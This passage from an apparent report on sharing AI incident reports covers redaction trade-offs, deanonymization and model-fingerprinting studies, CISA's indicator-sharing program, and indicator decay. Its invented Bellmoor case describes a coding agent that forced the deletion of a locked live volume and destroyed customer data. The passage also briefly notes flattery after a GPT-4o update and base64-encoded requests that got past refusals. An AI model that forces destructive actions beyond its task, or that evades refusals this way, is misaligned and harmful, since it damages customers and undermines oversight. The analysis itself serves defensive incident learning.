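Bellmoor's fix shows why a recipient needs the other fields too. The fix deals with the account and the force option but doesn't change the 50-line limit or address the unread alerts. Another company that copied only the fix would leave the same gaps.

Sometimes the behavior itself identifies the company. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A sanitized version might read "an edit to a chatbot's instructions made it raise one political topic everywhere". That version keeps a useful lesson, to test system prompt edits before release, but it would also have identified xAI to anyone who had followed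 the news.

Dates can also reveal the developer. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter its users, and later suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause this. Other developers could use that explanation without the date. But "a chatbot became too flattering after an update in April 2025" would have pointed to OpenAI even without a product name.

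### Hiding among eight companies

Fields that reveal little separately can identify a company when a report combines them. Suppose, for illustration, that eight companies train frontier models. Bellmoor's report says that the developer offers its model only through its own service, which is true of four of them. It also says that the product is a coding agent that runs commands for customers, which four of them sell, and that a new version of the model came out in April, which is true of two.

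If the details are independent of each other, the probability that all three fit a given company is ½ × ½ × ¼, or 1 in 16. Of the seven other possible developers, an average of 7 ÷ 16, or about 0.44, would fit all three. The chance that none of them fits is (15/16)⁷, or about 64%. The last column of the next table applies the same fractions to a company among 4,000 businesses that use AI agents.

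| What the report reveals | Other developers that fit, on average | Chance that no other developer fits | Other businesses that fit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group | 7 | 0% | 3,999 |
| Also the class of model | 3.5 | 1% | 2,000 |
| Also the type of product | 1.75 | 13% | 1,000 |
| Also the month of the update | 0.44 | 64% | 250 |

Using the previous section's measure, the three details together supply 4 bits of information about the source. Singling out one of eight developers takes only 3 bits, while singling out one of 4,000 businesses takes about 12. Details that don't identify a clinic or freight company can therefore still expose the developer of the model that business uses.

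The details may not be independent. If the companies that sell coding agents also update their models most often, more companies would fit the description than the table suggests. But other facts make the source easier to identify. Each of the eight developers that receive the report from Bellmoor knows whether the incident was its own, so if only two of them fit the description, the one that didn't have the incident knows the other did. Outsiders can also guess better if they know which candidates have the most users, as with the shortened network addresses, though they may still guess wrong and blame a company that had no incident.

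### What language models can recognize

Until recently, a vague report also had some protection because tracing its source took hours of skilled work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that protection remains. They summarized what 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News had written and removed names, links and account handles. All of these users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent with web search identified 226 of them, or 67%, and about 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never tried to hide, so Lermen and colleagues expect most pseudonymous accounts to be harder to identify.

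Their second test is closer to incident reporting because an organization did the redaction. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of these and, after checking the matches by hand, judged that it had identified nine people correctly and two wrongly, though they can't be certain. By their count, an earlier attack on the same interviews, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), made six identifications in 24 attempts. The scientists had described their research projects, which an agent can match with published papers. A company's incident may leave a similar public trail in release notes, outage notices and customer complaints.

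Readers of an incident report from a frontier developer have a short list of candidates, which makes the developer easier to identify. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether readers of an anonymized scientific paper could pick its author from a few likely candidates. Human researchers chose correctly 11% of the time and language models 42%.

If the report quotes the agent, the agent's writing style is also evidence of who developed it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell apart responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, which all come from different developers. They then had another model rewrite the responses, and trained and tested the program again on the rewritten text.

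| Text | Correct developer identified |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Random guessing | 20% |

Paraphrasing did very little to hide which model wrote a text. Summarizing hid much more, but the program still identified the model almost three times as often as chance. The program had learned from 10,000 examples per model, and its accuracy leveled off at about 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Bellmoor's two sentences of quoted reasoning would therefore reveal less than a full page. The models date from 2024, but anyone with access to current ones can collect new examples.

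A model's actions can identify it even in a report that contains no quotations. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of browsing agents that ran on 14 different models. Their program's average score for identifying the model, where 1 is perfect, was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An edited list of ten steps is therefore much safer to share than a complete log.

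The pauses between actions were the strongest clue. Adding random delays made the original program less accurate, but retraining it on delayed traces restored most of its accuracy, because it could use the actions themselves. Deleting the times from a trace would probably not be enough either. A program trained on agents in one scaffold was almost useless on agents in another, so an outsider would need traces from Bellmoor's own product, which a competitor could get by becoming a customer.

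In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave agents deliberately awkward inputs and recorded how each one tried to repair the error when a tool rejected its command. They correctly picked the model out of six 96% of the time when they kept the repairs in order, compared with 77% when they only counted the types of repair. The order of steps also explains Bellmoor's accident, in which the agent met a locked volume and then forced the deletion. Removing the order would make the agent harder to recognize, but it would also remove the lesson. However, the 96% accuracy required 50 inputs chosen to provoke revealing errors. Accuracy fell to 65% with a single input, and an ordinary incident gives readers only one error, which wasn't chosen to be revealing.

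A system prompt can also leave traces in an agent's answers. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) identified the underlying model from conversations with 98% accuracy and distinguished between two system prompts with 91% accuracy. The results depended on the model and on how similar the prompts were.

Better rewriting may offer some protection. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, had an agent explain which features of a text revealed its author, then used the explanation to guide a rewrite. The rewrites made authors harder to identify and preserved the meaning. Their experiments used news articles, so it is unclear whether an engineer could still diagnose a failure from a trace rewritten this way.

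### Bellmoor's report after sanitization

In a light sanitization, Bellmoor replaces names, quotations and exact times with functional descriptions but keeps the order of events:

> In spring 2026 a developer's coding agent was working on a customer's vague request to free space on a test server. Its instructions were to solve problems itself and ask questions only as a last resort. Its account could delete both test and live data. The software around the model truncated the list of storage volumes, so the agent never saw the label that marked one of them as live. It tried to delete that volume and failed because the volume was in use. It inferred from the volume's name that it held test data and forced the deletion, which also destroyed the backup copies. A monitor raised an alert within a minute, but nobody was watching. The customer permanently lost several days of live data. The agent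 now has a test-only account and needs a person's approval to force a deletion.

In a heavy one, little remains except the outcome:

> In the first half of 2026, an AI coding assistant deleted some of a customer's data during routine maintenance. The developer has since restricted the assistant's permissions and improved oversight.

A second company with a similar coding agent could make the following repairs from each version.

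| Repair | Full report | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent an account that reaches only test data | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Require approval for forced deletions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warn the agent when the software shortens a list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Have someone respond to alerts at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change instructions that discourage questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replace stowctl 5.1 or keep backups elsewhere | Yes | Only the backups | No |
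| Test Lark 4.2 before using it further | Yes | No | No |

The heavy version might prompt the second company to review its agent's permissions, but it leaves out which permission mattered. "Improved its oversight" could refer to almost anything. The second company could make most of the repairs using the light version, because the lesson depends mainly on how the parts of the system interacted, and Bellmoor can describe that without naming the parts. Since the case is invented, it shows only that this result is possible, not how often it would occur with real reports.

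The light version also protects Bellmoor reasonably well against readers who have only the text. It reveals the type of product but not the class of model or the update. Under the earlier assumptions, an average of 3.5 other developers would fit the description, and the chance that none did would be under 1%. Quillmere's staff would still recognize the incident, and if Quillmere had complained in public, anyone could match the two accounts.

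Bellmoor has to decide whether to mention the model update five days before the accident. An engineer could use that detail to investigate whether the new version was more likely to override errors. But including the month of the update would raise the chance that no other developer fits the description, from under 1% to 39%. "Shortly after a model update" would be a reasonable compromise, though a reader could still compare it with the eight companies' update dates.

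### Where functional descriptions fail

A functional description works best for permissions. An engineer who reads "an account that could delete test and live data" knows what to check, whichever cloud service she uses. But the description needs to be specific. The OECD form has four levels of autonomy, and the highest, in which no human is in the loop, could include both an agent that can only read files and one that can delete backups.

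Functional descriptions are inadequate when the fault lies in a particular product. The loss of backup copies during a forced deletion is a quirk of stowctl 5.1, and other users of that tool need to know its name. The light version's wording, "forced the deletion, which also destroyed the backup copies", makes this sound like a general property of forced deletions. If thousands of companies use stowctl, naming it barely helps anyone identify Bellmoor. Bellmoor should therefore keep the names of widely used tools, unless there is another reason to withhold them, and describe in-house tools by function.

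The exact wording of a request can also cause the failure. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which AI systems refused a malicious request in plain English but complied when it was written in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. A sanitized report that said only "a user made a malicious request" would omit the reason the request worked. "A user made a malicious request in encoded form" would tell other developers what to test without giving them the request itself.

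The model's name is the hardest detail to replace with a general description. A business that reads only "a frontier model" can't tell whether it uses the model that failed. If the shared report leaves out the name, Bellmoor, the developer, would have to warn its customers separately. Other developers need the name less, because they mainly want to know whether their own models would do the same thing.

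Like the clinic's paraphrase, a functional description can lead readers to the wrong fix, especially if its writer misunderstood the cause. If Bellmoor's engineers hadn't noticed the 50-line limit, they might have written that the agent "ignored a label marking the volume as live", even though the label had never reached the model.

Bellmoor could check its description before sharing it by building a mock server with invented names and the features it believes mattered: a shortened list, a locked volume, a force option and an account with too much access. It could then run its own agent there many times, since the same model may act differently on each run. If the agent sometimes forces the deletion, Bellmoor can share the mock server so that other developers can try their own agents on it. If the agent never does, the description is probably missing something that contributed to the accident.

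## What cyber threat reports without context failed to convey

Network defenders have years of experience with reports that provide indicators without their context. The best-documented example is CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the agency set up in March 2016 to meet the requirements of a 2015 law. The Office of Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) has reviewed the program five times. Recipients have repeatedly complained that the indicators come with too little context for them to decide what to do. Sanitization may be one cause, since CISA hides where each indicator came from and removes personal and classified information, but context can also be missing because nobody collected it or entered it in the form.

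### How an indicator passes through the program

Suppose a malicious program on a bank's computer keeps contacting the address 203.0.113.7. An analyst at the bank puts the address in a STIX file and adds a note: "Arrived in an email to Maria Lindqvist in payments. Sends copied passwords to this address every night." Her software sends the file to CISA over an encrypted connection.

An automated check searches the file for possible personal information and finds Lindqvist's name in the note. According to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), CISA marks the note as "under review" and sends everything else to the other participants. A CISA analyst then reads the note, removes the name because it has no bearing on the threat, and releases the rest. CISA also withholds the bank's identity. If all goes well, the other participants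 lose only the names of the bank and its employee, but their security tools receive the address before the note that explains it.

Indicators from classified sources are shared more slowly. Analysts receive them by email, type them into a top-secret system, remove the classified information and email what remains to the unclassified system. The background information may stay classified, according to DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). If an intelligence agency had learned about the IP address 203.0.113.7 by spying on the attackers, recipients might get the address with no explanation of why they should block it.

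### What recipients found missing

For the 2020 review, DHS OIG asked 44 participants for their views, and 17 replied. Eleven, including six of the seven private organizations, said the indicators lacked the context needed to choose a response. Six had to add information from other sources, and five called the program effective or helpful. The sample is small, and dissatisfied participants may have been more likely to reply. But the auditors heard the same complaint when they interviewed eight organizations for the 2022 review.

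"Context" covers several things in these reviews. DHS OIG's own examples are network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which most people in the field would call indicators. Indicators can serve as context for each other. An analyst who receives only the bank's address can search her network traffic for it, but if she also has the malicious program's fingerprint, she can search her computers too. Other recipients told the auditors in 2017 that they often couldn't tell whether to act on an indicator or just be aware of it. The 2022 review repeats a more basic finding by the intelligence community's inspector general, that much of the information in AIS came with no explanation of why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant.

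Poor vetting made the lack of context worse. Some federal agencies had shared unconfirmed or low-confidence indicators, which set off false alarms in other participants' security tools. The public feed also included items known to be harmless, and CISA improved its list of items never to share in response. Some agencies could filter out the weaker indicators, but others lacked the expertise or tools. DHS OIG warned that participants might block legitimate addresses and then lose confidence in the feed.

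More recent evidence is mixed. For DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), auditors contacted 135 participants and heard back from 10, all private organizations. Those they interviewed found AIS useful and effective, but so few replies, none of them federal, can't show that the earlier problems have gone away. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines audits of seven federal bodies, reports that the Department of Commerce still had these problems in 2023 and 2024. Commerce told its auditors that many AIS indicators lacked context or enough information to judge whether they were still relevant.

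The same joint report concludes that federal agencies generally shared indicators in a "timely and adequate" manner. It counts sharing as adequate if the indicators are relevant and meaningful and the agency protects them from unauthorized access. An address can meet that standard and still leave an analyst unsure whether to block it, so a clean compliance audit is weak evidence that recipients can use the indicators.

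### Participants and volume

CISA reported the following numbers to the auditors.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | About 180,000 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
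| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Almost all participants received indicators without contributing any. In 2017, 2 of 188 participants contributed indicators, and in 2018, 9 of 252 did. DHS OIG considered this the main obstacle to better information. Agencies that didn't contribute pointed to small staffs and limited resources, and some participants didn't understand how to submit anything.

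The volume of shared indicators depended on a few contributors. A federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them in 2022. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, a news story on the 2024 review, quotes the auditors as saying the agency had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into AIS. CISA also paused promoting the program in May 2022 without explaining why.

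A single cybersecurity company reversed the fall after joining in March 2024. It supplied 89% of that year's indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without the company, the open collection would have received about 545,000 indicators in 2024, slightly more than the 514,000 it received in 2023.

The totals also appear to count many indicators twice, so the peak of 12 million shouldn't be read as 12 million separate warnings. The 2024 figure adds the open and federal collections together, and the company put about 4.4 million indicators into each, probably the same ones. The figures for 2017 and 2018 equal the rounded number sent to federal agencies plus the number sent to private organizations, although the 2020 review notes that the federal number already included the private one. For 2019 and 2020, DHS OIG couldn't verify the totals.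 CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases, and they showed the auditors two conflicting diagrams of the data flow.

### GRIZZLY STEPPE and Burlington Electric

The AIS reviews rarely follow one indicator to the person who had to act on it. A public report, *GRIZZLY STEPPE*, makes that possible. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published this 13-page account of Russian hacking on 29 December 2016. It described how two groups had broken into an American political party, listed dozens of names associated with Russian hackers, and gave general security advice. The agencies also released a file of indicators that included 876 network addresses.

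For most of the addresses, readers couldn't learn which group had used them, when, or for what purpose. The purpose matters because an address the hackers used to send deceptive emails requires a different search from one that received stolen files. Readers also couldn't tell strong evidence from weak.

Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, published *Critiques of the DHS/FBI's GRIZZLY STEPPE Report* the day after the report came out. He objected that readers couldn't tell newly declassified government information from material that private companies had already published. The report's list of names mixed hacking groups with malicious programs and included "Powershell backdoor", a general type of tool. He expected the indicators to produce many false alarms. The journalist Micah Lee then checked the report's 876 IP addresses for *The Intercept* and found that at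 least 367 (42%) were or had recently been exit points of Tor, a network that anyone can use to browse anonymously.

Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, searched its systems for the indicators and found a match on one laptop, which wasn't connected to the equipment that runs the power grid. On 30 December *The Washington Post* reported, citing officials, that Russian hackers had broken into the American grid. Three days later the newspaper reported that this was apparently wrong. An employee had checked his Yahoo email, and his laptop had connected to one of the listed addresses. Officials told the company that other organizations around the country had seen traffic with the same address.

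The agencies had correctly warned that some traffic with the listed addresses might be legitimate, but the warning applied to the whole list, so it couldn't help Burlington Electric judge its one match. A note that the address also carried ordinary Yahoo traffic would have helped without revealing anything about any victim. Missing context was only part of the problem, because officials and the newspaper had also made the match public before anyone had finished investigating it.

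A hypothetical example shows how much a little context can matter. Suppose 10,000 organizations search their logs for the listed addresses, and the 10 that the hackers have attacked all find a match. If 5% of the others have also connected to a listed address through ordinary traffic, about 500 more organizations find a match. Only 10 of the roughly 510 matches, or 2%, come from attacks.

Now suppose the report adds that the hackers used the address only in a certain month and over a certain port. If 1% of the innocent matches fit both details, about 5 remain alongside the 10 real ones, so two matches in three come from attacks. The two details don't identify any organization the hackers attacked.

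### What measurements of threat feeds add

Two studies of feeds outside AIS suggest that recipients often can't make up for missing context by checking an indicator against other feeds.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) analyzed about eight months of data from 47 feeds of network addresses and 8 feeds of file fingerprints, some free and some paid. It compared the feeds with each other and with independent measurements. Most addresses appeared in only one feed, and even feeds that resembled each other often shared only about 10% of their entries. An analyst who finds a suspicious address in one feed will therefore usually not find it in a second, but she can't conclude much from that, because the other feeds would probably have missed the address even if it was hostile.

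The researchers measured coverage with a network telescope, a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a normal reason to contact these addresses, so most traffic to them comes from computers scanning the internet for targets. Most of the feeds contained fewer than 2% of the scanners the telescope recorded. Coverage reached only about 10% even for the largest and most active scanners.

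Accuracy is harder to measure because there is no complete list of harmless addresses. Li and colleagues looked for entries that were almost certainly useless or risky to block. They found addresses that internet traffic could not have reached, and others that belonged to popular websites or to content delivery networks shared by many sites. Larger feeds were not reliably more accurate than smaller ones.

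Li and colleagues also found that few providers explained how they collected their data. Many entries had only a label such as "scan" or "botnet", and some only "malicious" or "suspicious". A recipient who doesn't know how a provider detects scanners can't tell whether one connection attempt was enough to put an address on the list. Some providers may keep their methods secret to protect their business, which would be a form of sanitization, but the researchers didn't measure how often that was the reason.

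*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators of two leading commercial providers with each other and with four large free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for the 22 hacking groups that both providers claimed to track, the average overlap between their indicators was only 2.5% to 4.0%.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services, and found that low coverage and small volume bothered them less than researchers had assumed. These customers seemed to care most about saving their analysts' time. They judged a service mainly by informal impressions, such as whether its material fitted their work, and seldom measured its quality. A provider that sends a few well-explained warnings can therefore be worth more to them than one that sends millions of addresses. Fourteen interviews can't show how common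 this view is, but it matches what AIS recipients told the auditors.

### Where the context went missing

The audits point to more than one reason for the missing context. Agencies removed some of it on purpose, and the evidence for this is clearest for classified information. The Treasury told its auditors that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, which made the information much less useful. When the agencies declassified it, they often shared it "without any accompanying context", according to IC OIG. Even the Department of Homeland Security's analysts had trouble assembling a full picture in 2017, because the department kept its classified and unclassified databases separate, according to Security Magazine.

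CISA also tried sharing classified indicators without declassifying them, through a separate service for a small number of approved companies. It shared 13,163 indicators in 2020 and 2,315 in 2023, then shut the service down that December. CISA had decided that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than their presumed successes justified.

There is much less evidence that privacy redaction made reports less useful. The 2020 and 2022 reviews attribute the poor quality of AIS to too few contributors, limited software, delayed technical standards and a lack of staff, and neither lists redaction as a cause. Network indicators contain little personal information, as NIST's guide notes. But the automated check for personal information pulls out free text for review, and free text is where a contributor would explain an indicator. No review counts how many notes CISA's analysts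 shortened, so the loss of context could be larger than the reviews suggest.

Hiding the contributor makes it harder for recipients to judge whether an indicator is reliable. The Treasury's security operations center accepts indicators only from sources with a proven record, and it can't check the record of a contributor it can't identify. Giving each contributor a permanent pseudonym would let recipients learn whose indicators were reliable, but with only nine contributors, as in 2018, recipients could probably identify some of them.

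In other cases there was no context to remove, so deleting less would not have improved the reports. A sensor records the address and time of a connection attempt, but not who was behind it or why. An agency that shares an unconfirmed malware indicator hasn't yet established what the file does. Some federal agencies told CISA that they lacked the experience to produce indicators that others would find valuable. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be a developer that never kept the agent's trace, or that deleted it after 30 days and began investigating on day 40.

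Contributors also had context that never made it into AIS. DHS OIG found that some AIS fields that could have held context were restricted or not required. Some federal agencies ignored an agreement to mark each indicator with its original source, its last known activity and the characteristics of the threat. Smaller agencies and companies could email reports written for people to read, but they lacked the staff and technology to convert them into the AIS format, so security tools couldn't process their explanations.

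CISA tried to fix the form in March 2022 with a new version of AIS that had more fields for context, a better confidence score and an "opinion" score that shows whether CISA could corroborate an indicator from other sources. Commerce's complaint covers 2023 and 2024, after the change, so better fields were evidently not enough. The opinion score can help a recipient decide which alert to examine first, but it doesn't show what the attackers did with an address. Designers of AI incident forms face the same problem, since a busy reporter can leave optional fields blank without intending to hide anything.

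Robert M. Lee speculated that capable analysts had contributed good material to GRIZZLY STEPPE and that reviews, management approval and sanitization had then removed most of its value. He also thought the agencies had rushed the report. On 10 February 2017 the Department of Homeland Security published a longer analysis, which arranged the evidence by stage of attack and added rules for detecting the hackers' tools. The government therefore had at least some of the missing context when it published the first report, or obtained it within six weeks. The published documents don't show whether someone cut that context from the first report or the agencies didn't have time to include it.

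### What bare indicators can do

Some recipients have a good reason to want only the indicators. A firewall can block an address within seconds without anyone reading an explanation, and AIS is free to join. The Department of Justice created what IC OIG calls "numerous detection rules" with a commercial tool that received AIS indicators. Some participants in the 2020 review said the indicators weren't very accurate but still found them beneficial.

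Whether to block without context depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that a connection to an address is part of an attack, B the loss that blocking the attack would prevent, and C the cost of blocking a legitimate connection. Blocking makes sense when:

> p × B > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as p > C / (B + C). If an attack would do 100 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate connection, the threshold is 1 in 101, or about 1%. An organization could then reasonably block an address with only a 2% chance of being hostile. If an attack would do only 10 times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the organization should not block the same address.

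The case for sharing indicators without context is therefore strongest when blocking them would affect few legitimate users. The fingerprint of a known malicious program is a good example, because it matches only exact copies of that program, and hardly anyone has an innocent reason to keep one. Blocking an address that belongs to a popular email service, however, would affect many legitimate users. Recipients can find some context themselves, such as who runs an address. Commerce used outside software to add context to its AIS indicators, as did several participants in the 2020 review. Other facts, such as what the program on the bank's computer did every night, can come only from someone who saw the attack.

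Even recipients who only want to block indicators need a way to sort them. DHS OIG reports that participants have told CISA they have less trouble with the number of indicators than with picking out those that matter to their industry. Some can't load every indicator because their security equipment has limited storage. A summary of the 2023 joint audit on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, lists AIS's "one all-inclusive feed" among the most significant barriers. An industry label, a date and a confidence level would add only three short fields and usually reveal little about the source, at least in an industry with many members.

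No one knows how many attacks AIS has stopped. CISA spends about $1 million a month to run it, but neither AIS nor CISA's web form for submitting indicators is designed to record whether anyone uses the indicators. The evidence for and against sharing indicators without context therefore consists mostly of opinions from the few participants who answered the auditors. A sharing program for AI incidents could collect better evidence by asking recipients to report which warnings led them to change something.

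Indicators without context would sometimes work for AI systems too. If one company reports the exact text of a prompt that bypasses models' safeguards, another can block that text without knowing who wrote it or what happened next. An accident such as Bellmoor's gives other companies little to block, because engineers and their agents also force deletions in legitimate work.

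## How quickly shared details lose their value

An indicator can be accurate and well explained when an organization shares it but useless a week later, because attackers change their equipment and owners repair their systems. This loss of value is called indicator decay. Sanitization makes it worse because reviewing a report delays its release.

### The Pyramid of Pain

In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble it causes attackers when defenders can recognize and block each one. The table starts with the indicators at the bottom of the pyramid, which attackers can change most easily.

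| Level | Example | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprints | The fingerprint of one malicious program | Change a single bit of the file |
| Network addresses | 203.0.113.7 | Switch to another address |
| Domain names | evil.net | Register and host a new name, which can take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Traces on networks and computers | A stray space in the name a scanning program gives itself | Work out what gave the program away, then fix it |
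| Tools | A password cracker | Find or write another one and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Stealing stored login data and reusing it | Learn a new way of working |

Bianco wrote the post after the security company Mandiant published a long report on one hacking group. He complained that readers were discussing the report's list of domain names and mostly ignoring an appendix on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved.

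Indicators at the upper levels of the pyramid last longer but are harder to use. Paine (2023) notes in *Indicators of Compromise*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document, that indicators become less precise toward the top. For example, logging in with a stolen password looks much like ordinary work.

For *MalNet*, Davanian and Faloutsos (2022) ran 1,447 malicious programs that infect internet-connected devices, each on the day it became public. They recorded the addresses of the control servers, the computers from which attackers send the programs commands. Close to two-thirds of the servers had an observed life of one day. The programs broke into devices through 12 known weaknesses, nine of which were more than four years old. Most of the addresses were therefore useful for about a day, while advice to repair those weaknesses would have been useful for years.

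### A formula for decay

Some sharing platforms calculate decay automatically. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, proposed this formula for MISP, an open-source platform for sharing indicators:

> score = base × (1 − (t / τ)^(1/δ))

The base is a starting score between 0 and 100 that reflects confidence in the source and any labels on the indicator. The variable t is the time since anyone last saw the indicator in use, and τ is the time at which the score reaches zero, in the same units. A larger decay speed, δ, makes the score fall faster at the start. Each new sighting resets t to zero and restores the base score.

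With a base of 80 and τ = 30 days, the scores are:

| Days since last sighting | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 79 | 69 | 51 |
| 15 | 60 | 40 | 23 |
| 25 | 24 | 13 | 7 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Iklody and colleagues argue that a network address's score should fall slowly at first, because attackers are probably still using the address, and then faster as more organizations block it and the attackers move on. The internet provider may then give the address to an innocent customer.

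One of the paper's examples doesn't match its formula. In the example, a compromised web server has a base score of 80, a lifetime of one week and δ = 0.55, and its score is supposed to halve in 48 hours. The formula gives a score of about 72 after 48 hours, and the score takes nearly five days to fall to 40. Halving it in 48 hours requires a δ of about 1.8. Since 1 ÷ 1.8 is about 0.55, the paper probably gives the exponent 1/δ in place of δ. Anyone who copied the setting would trust old addresses for longer than intended.

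The formula also doesn't measure how long indicators last, because its users choose τ and δ. MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019) explains how they can set both values and filter out expired indicators. Their choices can greatly change an indicator's score. In a study described by SANS, a security training organization, an 18-day-old domain name linked to one hacking group scored 64 out of 100 under the standard formula, but 3.25 after the researcher adjusted it to how long that group kept its domains.

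Sanitization can remove information that recipients need to calculate a score. Hiding the source removes part of the basis for the starting score, and blurring the date removes t, the time since the last sighting. If a report dated 20 March says that attackers used an address in "early 2026", the last sighting could have been that morning or in January. With a lifetime (τ) of 30 days, the score could be 80 or zero. *Optimizing IOC Retention Time*, a November 2025 post by the security company Netresec, advises anyone who publishes indicators to include the date they last confirmed each one was active. A bank could check that a hostile server is still running and share the date of the check, which reveals little about when the bank was attacked.

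### How long malicious addresses last

Phishing pages, which imitate real websites to collect passwords, are among the shortest-lived indicators. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tracked 286,237 of them from an industry feed, visiting each one every 30 minutes until it disappeared. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured the time between a campaign's first and last victims. *INFERMAL* (2025) found that complaints to the companies that register domain names made little difference to how soon phishing sites disappeared. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021) followed links that users had reported in public.

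Control servers tend to last longer. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) used daily internet scans in April 2025 to find servers running Cobalt Strike and Viper, two programs that attackers use to control computers. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, tracked more than 10,000 control servers of many kinds in 2020.

| What the researchers followed | How long it lasted | Source |
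|---|---|---|
| Phishing domains | Mean of 70 minutes if reported, 61 if not | *INFERMAL* |
| Phishing pages, after someone had reported them | Median 5.5 hours, mean 54 hours | Lee and colleagues |
| Phishing campaigns, from first to last victim | Mean of about 21 hours | Oest and colleagues |
| Phishing links reported on Twitter | 39% still active after a day, 31% after a week | *Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* |
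| Cobalt Strike servers | Median 5 days, mean 11.2 days | Censys |
| Viper servers | Median 18.5 days, mean 17.4 days | Censys |
| Control servers of many kinds | Mean 54.8 days | Recorded Future |

The figures differ partly because a few long-lived sites raise the mean. One phishing page in Lee and colleagues' collection lasted 38 days. Censys looked at a single month, so it couldn't record a lifetime longer than 30 days, and the true averages are probably higher than the ones it reported.

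The measured time also depends on when counting starts. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) counted from domain registration and found that names attackers had registered for phishing took a median of 16.3 days to appear on a blocklist. The median was 86 days for legitimate domains that attackers had taken over. A phishing site that disappears hours after its discovery may therefore have had a domain name for weeks.

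Some malicious networks last longer than any estimate. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found that Mozi, a network of infected devices that pass instructions to each other without a central server, was still active more than two years after its supposed takedown in 2023. Giving shared details about Mozi a fixed expiry date would have been a mistake. The MISP formula resets after each sighting to avoid this problem.

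Keeping expired indicators also causes problems. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) checked up to 50 websites from old collections of fraudulent text messages and found that nearly all of them were harmless by then. A company that still blocked those sites would mostly be stopping legitimate traffic. Netresec says false alarms from old indicators can make analysts overlook real alarms, and suggests monitoring an address for about two weeks after it was last seen.

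### What review time costs

Many indicators have expired by the time other organizations receive them. According to Netresec, Recorded Future found that control servers appeared in other sources an average of 33 days after its own scans detected them. Researchers need time to take a malicious program apart, write about it and get approval to publish. In Lee and colleagues' study, Google's browser blocklist took an average of 4.5 days to flag the phishing pages it detected, about 20 times the median life of a page.

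A longer review can therefore improve a report but leave recipients with fewer usable addresses. Suppose a bank discovers 20 Cobalt Strike servers on their first day online, and they last as long as those in the Censys data. About 10 will still be running after 5 days and about 5 after 19 days. Suppose recipients can use 60% of the live addresses in a hasty report but 90% of those in a carefully checked one, because the bank has removed mistakes and added explanations. A hasty report sent on the first day gives them 12 usable addresses, while a careful one gives them about 9 if it takes 5 days and 4 or 5 if it takes 19.

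CISA's indicator program partly avoids this delay by sending out an address immediately and holding only the free-text note for review. This order makes sense because an explanation of what a malicious program does usually stays useful longer than the address.

The details of an AI accident that identify its source are often the first to lose their value. The clinic's file name, migrate_old.txt, is useless to a defender once the file is gone, and the model version matters much less once the vendor has replaced it. But the observation that an agent may search for a password after a permission error could remain useful for years.

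Removing the model version does the most damage in the first few weeks, when other customers may be running the same model. The clinic could quickly send the version to those customers under a restrictive Traffic Light Protocol label and leave it out of the public report.

### What goes stale in an AI report

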